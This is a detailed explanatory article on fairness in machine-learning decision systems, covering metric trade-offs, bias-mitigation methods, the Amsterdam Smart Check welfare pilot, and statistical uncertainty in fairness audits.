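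Any two of the seven definitions can hold together, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can. In one of the five, the third definition adds nothing, because any model with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates across groups also has the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. The first model in the earlier example had all three, with two false negatives for every false positive in both groups. Another of the five combines demographic parity with equalized odds, and only a model no better than random selection can satisfy it.

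A set of fairness metrics can also be achievable but limit accuracy for one group. Defrance and De Bie illustrate this with COMPAS, using base rates of 54% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants. Suppose a developer wants equal false positive rates and equal predictive values, since both concern people wrongly rated as dangerous. By Defrance and De Bie's formulas, a model that makes any false positives must then miss at least 36% of the Black defendants who reoffend, so its accuracy for Black defendants cannot exceed 81%, however accurate it is for white defendants.

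Combining demographic parity with predictive parity would make the model 11 points less accurate for Black defendants, which is exactly the difference in base rates. Equalized odds does not limit accuracy in this way and allows high accuracy for both groups. Defrance and De Bie still say that the choice of definitions is an ethical one, and that performance should be used only to rule out some options.

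### Reweighting the training data

A developer who finds an unacceptable gap can start with the data. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. In a common scheme, due to Kamiran and Calders, the weight for each combination of group and outcome is:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with that outcome) / share of people with both

In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, people with the outcome get a weight of 0.7 in group A and 1.75 in group B. People without it get 1.3 in group A and about 0.81 in group B. In the weighted data, both groups have a base rate of 35%. The developer then trains the model as usual.

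If the outcome is favorable, such as repaying a loan, reweighting tends to raise scores in group B and lower them in group A. The lender then approves applicants from group B who were just below the threshold and rejects applicants from group A who were just above it. If the outcome is unfavorable, such as fraud, more people in group B come under suspicion. If the original base rates were accurate, the new scores are no longer calibrated, so a lender would approve some people in group B who can't afford the loan.

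Reweighting changes what the model learns from, but it does not guarantee any particular result. The developer has to train the model and measure the gaps again, as Amsterdam did with the model described in the next section.

### Constraints in training

A developer can also build the fairness requirement into training. One method, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty for the errors that cause it, and trains again. After many rounds, it produces a mixture of models and picks one at random for each decision, so two people with identical files may get different answers.

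Other methods add the gap to the quantity that training minimises, with a weight that sets how much it counts. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (Rahman, Pan and Foulds, 2025) lets stakeholders divide the weight between accuracy and eight fairness metrics. Some of the metrics compare whole groups and others compare individuals with similar qualifications, so the people who set the weights also influence who benefits.

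A model can satisfy an equality constraint in two ways. If a hiring model misses 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, training could help it find more of the women or make it miss more of the men. The second result is called levelling down. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) notes that critics object to group metrics because enforcing equality can make every group worse off. He also identified cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off. An auditor therefore needs to see each group's rates before and after the constraint is applied, as well as the gap between them.

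### Thresholds set by group

Developers can change the threshold for each group without changing the model. They calculate the error rates at every possible threshold in each group and look for a combination that closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. If no single threshold gives the right rate, they can choose randomly between two. This works on a model bought from a vendor, since it needs only the scores, but the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision. Whether it may lawfully use that information is discussed under "What does the law require?"

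If a lender lowers the required score for one group from 86% to 80%, applicants in that group who score between 80% and 86% get loans they would have been denied. If it raises the requirement for another group, applicants in that group who score just above the old threshold are denied. The scores stay as well calibrated as before, but two people with the same score may now get different decisions.

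In September 2026 Narla published a test of this method on eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, law school, healthcare and education. The software set thresholds for either demographic parity or equalized odds. The demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap in nine of the 14 model-evaluation pairs where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four pairs where they had differed by less than five points. In agricultural lending, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

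Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The software reports the difference between the highest and lowest groups, however small, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. For one COMPAS model, the gap appeared to grow from 55 to 71 points, but it fell from 39 to 19 when Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people. In the fifth failure, the model had nearly memorised its training data, so thresholds chosen on those data worked badly on new people. Choosing them on separate data reversed the result.

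With tiny groups left out, the method narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The cases are not all independent, since two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data. The result for small gaps is based on only four cases, so it is a reason to check before intervening rather than a reliable rule.

How well a constraint worked also depended on the metric. For one model predicting students' mathematics results, the equalized odds constraint cut the gap in error rates by 64%, but the demographic parity constraint cut the gap in selection rates by only 9%. For one healthcare model, the reductions were 12% and 81% respectively.

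The most troubling result concerns a consumer loan model that had predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4% of all borrowers. Only 20% actually defaulted. If a lender refused everyone flagged, borrowers at every income level, including the lowest, would be worse off than before. The fairness constraint may not account for the whole increase, because the software also changed the measure of accuracy it was maximising, and Narla did not separate the two effects.

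### Searching among many models

A developer can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make mistakes on different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The developer can train many models with different settings and choose one with smaller gaps between groups, instead of altering a single model.

ManyFairHPO is a method for doing this with several metrics at once. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) presented it in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*. It treats each metric as a separate objective, so nobody has to decide in advance which one matters most:

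1. A search algorithm trains models with different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. It scores each on predictive performance and four fairness metrics.
2. It discards any model that another model matches on every objective and beats on at least one. The models that remain are called the Pareto front.
3. Stakeholders examine where the metrics conflict and what harm each choice might do.
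4. They give each objective a weight, and the method selects the model with the best weighted total.

Robertson and colleagues tested this on five standard datasets. Searching on all the metrics together gave trade-offs with predictive performance about as good as those from searching on one fairness metric at a time. They also compared ManyFairHPO with exponentiated gradient reduction on four of the datasets, using three types of model. For demographic parity, ManyFairHPO did better in most trials in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Which metrics conflicted, and how badly, depended heavily on the dataset, so a developer can't assume that a choice that worked on one dataset will work on another.

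The paper's law school example shows how the choice affects applicants by comparing a model chosen for demographic parity with one chosen for individual fairness. The first accepted 13% of Black applicants and the second 8%. The gap in acceptance rates between Black and white applicants was 18 points with the first model and 23 with the second. The first model turned away fewer qualified Black applicants, but it also accepted more who were unqualified according to the data. The paper raises the concern that if those students struggled, their results could reinforce prejudice against later applicants. The example's imaginary university and its diversity committee respond by moving some of the weight from demographic parity to individual fairness.

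A search of this kind may find a model that treats one group better with almost no loss in overall accuracy. Switching to that model still changes which individuals get a yes or a no, and the search can't find a model that the base rates make impossible.

### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

Many researchers and companies assume that a fairer model must be less accurate. One argument for this is that if a developer has already found the most accurate model possible, adding a requirement can only leave accuracy the same or reduce it.

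Than offers a more general proof. Suppose the best possible model would be wrong about 10% of group A and 20% of group B, because group B's outcomes are harder to predict. If the error rates are required to be equal, both must be at least 20%. With groups of equal size, the overall error rate rises from 15% to at least 20%, and all the extra mistakes are in group A. If both groups are equally hard to predict, however, the bound allows equal error rates without extra mistakes, so Than's conclusion that a trade-off is unavoidable whenever outcomes are uncertain goes further than the theorem.

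Gaps between groups can arise even when a perfect model exists, because small groups are harder to learn about from limited data. A model that is too simple to capture one group's patterns will also create a gap. In these cases, better data or a more flexible model could improve both fairness and accuracy.

Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that there is no general trade-off. Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, says one can arise only under three conditions:

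- The definition of fairness does not itself include accuracy.
- The recorded outcome closely tracks what the organisation really wants to know.
- The recorded outcome is not biased.

The first condition is too strong. Equalized odds and predictive parity can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone says they can't because both compare how accurate a model is across groups. A model can meet such a standard by being equally inaccurate for every group. A coin toss, for example, has the same error rates in every group, and Pleiss and colleagues could equalize errors only by making one group's scores worse.

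The other two conditions provide a stronger case. A model trained to predict arrests can do so accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Cofone cites an estimate that Black suspects are more than twice as likely to be arrested as white suspects. If so, lowering Black defendants' risk scores could make a model score worse when tested against arrest records but predict more accurately who will commit a crime. Cofone accepts that such a correction could go too far, and nobody can tell by how much without independent evidence about the bias.

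The measured loss of accuracy from making models fairer varies widely. Bell and colleagues cite work by Rodolfa and others on four public policy problems, where developers equalised false negative rates with a negligible loss of predictive value. In Narla's study, three models trained on the same law school data cut the gap in selection rates by 96% or 97%. Two of them lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the third lost one. A developer who says that fairness would reduce accuracy too much should therefore be able to show which alternatives they tried, and why they trust the outcome they measured accuracy against.

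## What happened when Amsterdam tried out a model adjusted for fairness?

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The first version wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data until the main gap closed. When the city ran the model on live applications, gaps appeared in the opposite direction, and the city dropped the project.

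The city gave reporters several versions of the model and ran their tests on its confidential data. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The reporters never saw individual records, so the analysis depends on the city's honesty, but they found no sign that anyone had altered the figures.

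### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. An investigation may delay benefits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from city policy adviser Harry Bodaar in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

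Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to protect applicants from debt, because people who receive too much have to pay back the excess. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

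The city knew how badly such a project could go, because a national system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model worked

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information contributed to a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether it needed investigating. A second employee then investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

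The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This category was broader than fraud, and the city admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. Such differences can be large. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026) reports that when Dutch officials chose by hand which students to visit in checks on student grants, they picked students with a non-European migration background six times as often as those of Dutch or European origin.

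The training cases also differed from the applications the model would later assess. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries in their ordinary work.

### What the first tests found

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were correct, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

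| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

We can recover the base rates from the last two rows. The wrongly flagged share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. For Dutch applicants, dividing 13.70 by 25.86 shows that 53% had nothing to investigate, so their base rate was about 47%. The same calculation gives non-Dutch applicants a base rate of about 60%.

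There were valid grounds both to defend the model and to criticize it. Its flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants, but among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

The model also doesn't seem to have been very good at finding problems. About 67% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged were worth investigating, but so were 60% of all non-Dutch applicants in the data. Its overall accuracy for this group was 58%, so flagging everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

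The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city measured its caseworkers' mistakes too, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Why the city chose the wrongly flagged share

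The city decided to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It regarded needless investigations as the main harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric emphasised efficiency too much and didn't capture the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The wrongly flagged share is easy to measure because it requires only each group's size and the results of investigating the people flagged. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people had nothing wrong with their applications.

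However, the city's metric can understate the gap among people who did nothing wrong. Under the first model, the wrongly flagged share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, while the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The ratios differ because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants in the data had nothing to investigate, so fewer could be wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered the wrongly flagged share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70%, their false positive rate would still have been about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

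The difference between the two metrics also depends on what share of applicants have something to investigate. If only 7% in each group did and the false positive rates stayed the same, the wrongly flagged shares would be about 24% and 41%, and the model would look much worse on the city's own metric.

### What reweighting changed

The city set out to correct the gaps by nationality, but not the gap between men and women. It gave more weight to Western applicants who were investigation-worthy and less to those who were not, and did the opposite for non-Western applicants. This is the same pattern as the Kamiran and Calders scheme described above.

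In testing, the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged became almost equal, as did the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children. Nationality wasn't among the model's 15 features, so reweighting could only change how the model used those features, and it did so for all applicants. This may be why a correction for nationality affected parents.

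Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treated migrants fairly on average might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. There are too many such combinations of traits for an auditor to check them all, and most contain few people.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports argues that these side effects are unavoidable. It says that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. More generally, it says that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

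The theorems do not show this, because they rule out only exact equality on every metric. The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The table shows the resulting gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points, and the gaps for an imaginary model that predicts perfectly.

| Gap in | First model | With a quarter of non-Dutch flags cancelled | Perfect model |
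|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| False discovery rate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 4 | Less than 1 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| False negative rate | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Cancelling flags at random would be a bad policy. It would miss a quarter of the problems the model had found among non-Dutch applicants, and it would treat people differently because of their nationality. But it would more than halve the gap in false positive rates without widening the gap in false discovery rates or selection rates. It would widen the gap in accuracy, so this example does not refute the more general claim. The perfect model does refute it, because every gap in the table is smaller than with the first model. No real model is perfect, but a better one could also have reduced several gaps at once.

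The false discovery gap grew in Amsterdam because different groups were worse off on different metrics. Reweighting made the model more likely to flag Western applicants and less likely to flag non-Western ones. That helps non-Dutch applicants on selection rates and false positive rates, which were both worse for them. But flagging more Dutch applicants usually means including weaker cases, so a larger share of those flags are wrong, and Dutch applicants already had the higher false discovery rate.

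### The pilot

In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on live applications, this time with real consequences for the people flagged. The pilot took place between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports, between April and August according to the City of Amsterdam's research platform, and between April and July according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

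The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. According to the reporters, investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The city's platform gives a more favorable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the reporters' findings. If investigations rose and the share that found a problem barely changed, the number of people wrongly investigated should have risen too.

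It is also unclear how the model was compared with caseworkers, because two accounts conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The developers had trained the model on cases that mostly warranted investigation, so it probably overestimated how often other applications did. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

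### Could the reversal be chance?

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model during the pilot. The reporters' articles don't break that total down by sex or nationality, and Lighthouse Reports refers readers to a separate dataset for those counts. A rough calculation from the total alone shows that the gap between men and women could easily be due to chance.

Suppose half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men (10%) and 98 women (12.2%). The rate for women is 22% higher, but a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than one time in 20. For a 22% difference to meet that standard, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 18% of men and 22% of women. If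 one sex had made more of the applications, those percentages would have had to be higher.

The reversal by nationality should also be tested for statistical significance. Lighthouse Reports calls the gap substantial, but even a large gap can be due to chance if the groups are small. Weerts, writing for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, recommends such a test but warns that a statistically significant gap isn't necessarily important.

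It therefore seems more accurate to call the results inconclusive than to say, as the reporters did, that bias had returned. But they don't show that the model was fair either. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

### Why the city stopped

De Koning and others on the team wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model, but the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. City council members backed the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

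The model's most persistent critics had wanted the city to stop before the pilot began. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it called for an end to the project, for three main reasons:

- Using age and similar characteristics to predict fraud was discriminatory.
- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing so much personal data was disproportionate.
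- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Removing them answered much of the first objection but not the other two, which would have applied even if the model had treated every group equally. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, saying that its members were very scared of another scandal.

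De Zwart also thought the problem went beyond the model's error rates. He credited the city with using every recommended tool for responsible AI, but considered the project "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he advised the city to stop because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify that risk. He suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

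Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was less comfortable with the decision. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and Berkers pointed out that this was a choice too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city has promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

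Bodaar now rules out using AI to assess welfare applicants. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) concludes that government risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations. The organisation wants governments to ban such systems and to stop using them in the meantime, van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

### What the public register still shows

The city registered Smart Check before the pilot so that residents could see how it worked. Its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use but still describes the pilot as under way, with the city to decide afterwards whether the new method is better for residents.

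The entry also still contains the city's original claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, judges applications better than staff do, and leads to fewer unnecessary investigations. The entry includes neither the pilot's results nor the city's reason for stopping.

The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, nearly two years after the alderman's decision. It changed at least two other entries in the Algorithm Register within about ten minutes of this one, so it may have been updating many entries at once without reviewing the content of each.

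## How far can a fairness result be trusted?

Amsterdam's pilot couldn't show whether the model really treated men and women differently, because a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. Statisticians call this sampling uncertainty. It exists because a different sample of people might have given a different result, and it shrinks as the sample grows. It is one part of epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that more knowledge could reduce. A fairness result can also be wrong because the labels are wrong or because conditions change after the test. Testing more people in the same way does not fix these errors, which require different evidence.

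### The margin of error

Suppose an auditor tests a model on people who don't have the outcome, 1,000 of them in one group and 100 in another. The model wrongly flags 100 people in the first group and 15 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 15%. The standard error of the five-point gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is:

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) = 0.037

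A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, here from about −2 to 12 points. If the auditor repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true gap. This interval includes both zero and 10 points, so the result is consistent with equal rates and also with a gap twice as large as the one observed.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Testing a million people in the larger group instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only from ±7.2 points to ±7.0.

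The auditor can work out in advance how many people a test needs. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that a real gap of a given size has a four in five chance of producing a statistically significant result. For rates of 10% and 15%, the number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Only people without the outcome count towards the 680, so if half of each group has the outcome, the auditor needs about 1,360 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 10% and 12.5%, takes about 2,500 people without the outcome in each group. The test with 1,000 and 100 people has only 27% power, so it would miss a real five-point gap nearly three times in four.

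To show that a gap is small, the whole confidence interval for the gap has to fit inside the tolerance. A test that finds no significant gap is not enough. With 680 people in each group and an observed rate of 10% in both, the interval would run from about −3 to 3 percentage points, which is good evidence that the gap is within a five-point tolerance.

Group size also limits what a test can detect. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group for which any result could count as evidence of discrimination. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, to show a significant disadvantage. With 34 members, the model would refuse all of them by chance nearly 3% of the time, and the test allows only 2.5% in each direction.

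In small groups, a fixed cut-off has the opposite problem of producing false alarms. Suppose a model selects 40% of a large group, and each member of a group of 25 also has a 40% chance of selection. The small group's observed rate will still differ from the large group's by more than 10 percentage points about three times in ten.

### Testing many metrics and groups

An audit of five metrics in four groups involves 20 comparisons. If the model were perfectly fair and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% significance level would give a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. Metrics calculated from the same confusion matrix tend to be correlated, so the real chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

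The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gap must be large enough that chance would produce it only 0.25% of the time. Detecting the five-point gap above then takes about 1,300 people per group instead of 680. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps.

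Corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms but make real gaps harder to detect, which benefits a developer who doesn't want to find any. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on a US health survey to predict how much medical care people would use, then compared groups on 134 attributes. The true positive rates of Black and white people differed by 12.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 tests, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4, so the gap was no longer significant. The gap in overall error rates also lost significance, but the gap in selection rates remained significant.

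Few auditors would have a reason to test all 134 attributes. A developer could make a racial gap look insignificant by adding dozens of irrelevant comparisons and correcting for all of them. The correction should cover only the comparisons the auditor listed beforehand and had a reason to make.

### The bootstrap

The formula for the standard error works for simple rates in large groups. The bootstrap is a more general method that also works for ratios, predictive values and other metrics:

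1. Start with the test results, which give each person's group, prediction and true outcome.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random, returning each person to the pool after each draw. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the fairness metric for the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is a 95% interval.

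*fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents free software for calculating fairness metrics with confidence intervals. Its example model predicts which patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days, and was tested on 1,076 patients. The positive predictive value was 62% for women and 66% for men. The interval for that gap runs from 21 points lower for women to 13 points higher, so the test provides very little evidence about whether the model satisfies predictive parity.

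The bootstrap only reuses people already in the sample. If a group had ten people without the outcome and the model flagged none of them, every bootstrap sample would also give a false positive rate of zero. The confidence interval would have zero width, wrongly suggesting that ten people were enough to determine the rate exactly.

### The Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian calculation avoids this problem by starting from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before the test. The result is a posterior, which states how plausible each rate is afterwards. For the groups of 1,000 and 100 people above, the steps are:

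1. Choose a prior. A flat prior treats every false positive rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
2. Update it with the counts. With 15 people wrongly flagged and 85 not, a flat prior becomes a distribution that statisticians call Beta(16, 86). For the larger group it becomes Beta(101, 901).
3. Draw one rate at random from each distribution and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat step 3 many thousands of times. The differences form the posterior for the gap.

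The middle 95% of this posterior runs from about −1 to 13 points, which is close to the confidence interval. A decision-maker can also use the posterior to get probabilities they are likely to ask for. There is about a 94% chance that the smaller group has the higher rate, a 54% chance that the gap is more than five points, and a 12% chance that it is more than 10.

For the group of ten with no false positives, the same method gives a range from almost zero to about 28%, which reflects the uncertainty far better than an interval of no width. However, in a group this small, the range depends heavily on the prior. Ferrara and colleagues use the Bayesian method when fewer than 30 people are selected or refused, either in the group or outside it, and the ordinary formula otherwise.

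### Aiming below the limit

These calculations treat the model as finished. A developer who trains a model to meet a fairness limit also needs to know how much the result depends on the training data. In September 2026 Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a nested bootstrap for this:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample from all the data and split it into a training part and a validation part.
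2. Draw a second bootstrap sample from the training part, and train a model on it with the required fairness limit.
3. Measure the model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then go back to step 1 and repeat the whole procedure.

This produces a spread of unfairness levels instead of a single figure. In the simplest version, Panero and colleagues measure unfairness as the share of the variation in a model's predictions that comes from sensitive attributes such as race and sex. At zero, the predictions are uncorrelated with those attributes, which is a weaker form of demographic parity. Their numbers therefore don't apply to gaps in error rates, although their reasoning does.

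Researchers used simulated data to study the Bayesian posterior for the true unfairness of models trained to meet an unfairness limit exactly. The true unfairness was more likely than not to exceed the limit, and in some cases could plausibly exceed it by 50%. The posterior narrowed with more data and widened when the sensitive attributes were more strongly correlated with the other information the model used.

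They also checked how often the bootstrap's 95% intervals for the effects of sensitive attributes contained the true value. No version of the bootstrap was best for every model. For models predicting a number, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained the true value only 89% to 94% of the time, and a more elaborate double bootstrap came closer to 95%. For models predicting a yes or no, the ordinary bootstrap was accurate and the double bootstrap fell short of 95%. A third version gave intervals about 20 times too long.

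On real data, the nested bootstrap gave unfairness levels centred close to the limit, and some exceeded it. The levels varied more for the 5,855 COMPAS defendants than for the 20,800 law students. In the COMPAS data, the researchers could not distinguish a model with a 20% limit from one with a 50% limit, because the intervals for the effects of race, sex and age overlapped.

A developer who aims exactly at a limit will exceed it about half the time. Suppose the limit is a gap of 10 points, and the gap varies between samples with a standard deviation of two points. To stay under the limit 95% of the time, the developer should aim for 10 − 1.645 × 2, or about 6.7 points. If the standard deviation is four points, the target drops to about 3.4. A stricter target may reduce accuracy, so collecting more data to reduce the variation can be the better option.

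Panero and colleagues point out that the bootstrap and the posterior are used to answer different questions. A regulator needs the bootstrap to judge whether a developer's procedure usually produces acceptable models, while an analyst needs the posterior to judge whether a particular model is acceptable. Panero and colleagues also argue against adjusting a finished model's outputs, because the developer then can't measure the uncertainty that arose in training. This objection matters less to an organisation that has bought a finished model and won't retrain it. It can apply the simple bootstrap to its own test results.

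### Errors that more data will not cure

All these intervals assume that the data measure the intended outcome and represent the people the model will be used on. If either assumption is false, a larger sample only narrows the interval around a wrong value.

**Labels.** When offences are recorded at different rates in two groups, an audit can find a gap in false positive rates that doesn't exist, however large the sample. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each group commit an offence, and a model flags 80% of the offenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. Suppose also that the police catch half the offenders in group A and a quarter in group B, whether or not the model flagged them. For every 1,000 people in each group, the records then show 900 in group A with no offence, of whom the model flagged 160, and 950 in group B, of whom it flagged 200.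 The measured false positive rates are 18% and 21%, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

In hiring, the label may only record whom an employer chose in the past. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics, which screened job applicants using online games, trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. If an employer had overlooked good candidates from one group, error rates measured against these labels would not reveal it.

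**Outcomes known for only some people.** A lender only learns whether someone repays if it approves them. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. Any number of the 400 it refused might have repaid too, so the lender could have approved anywhere from 57% to 100% of the applicants who would repay. Data on ten times as many applicants, with the same approval and repayment rates, would leave that range unchanged. To narrow it, the lender needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

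**Group membership.** When organisations don't know people's race or sex, some use software to guess it. Suppose a model's false positive rates are 10% for a majority of 900 people and 20% for a minority of 100, and the software guesses wrongly for a tenth of each group. It will label 180 people as the minority, half of them wrongly. The measured rates will be about 10% and 15%, which halves the gap. In *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025) show that more reliable guesses make estimates of fairness less biased and less variable. Wrong guesses can also exaggerate a gap, for instance if poor photographs cause errors in both the model and the software.

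Asking people their race avoids wrong guesses about it, but many don't answer. Race was missing for 60% of applicants in the pymetrics data, and those who reported it may have differed from those who did not.

A fairness test describes the people and conditions at the time of the test, so its result may not hold after launch. In the earlier example, a group with a base rate of 20%, a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5% had a positive predictive value of 75%. If the base rate falls to 10% and the error rates stay the same, the positive predictive value drops to 57%. If the other group's base rate hasn't changed, a model that had predictive parity at launch no longer has it. More data from before the launch would not have revealed this.

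### One hiring tool, two verdicts

Even with good data, the result of a fairness audit can depend on how the auditor sets up the test. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, the company's models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. Employers usually rejected the rest without further consideration.

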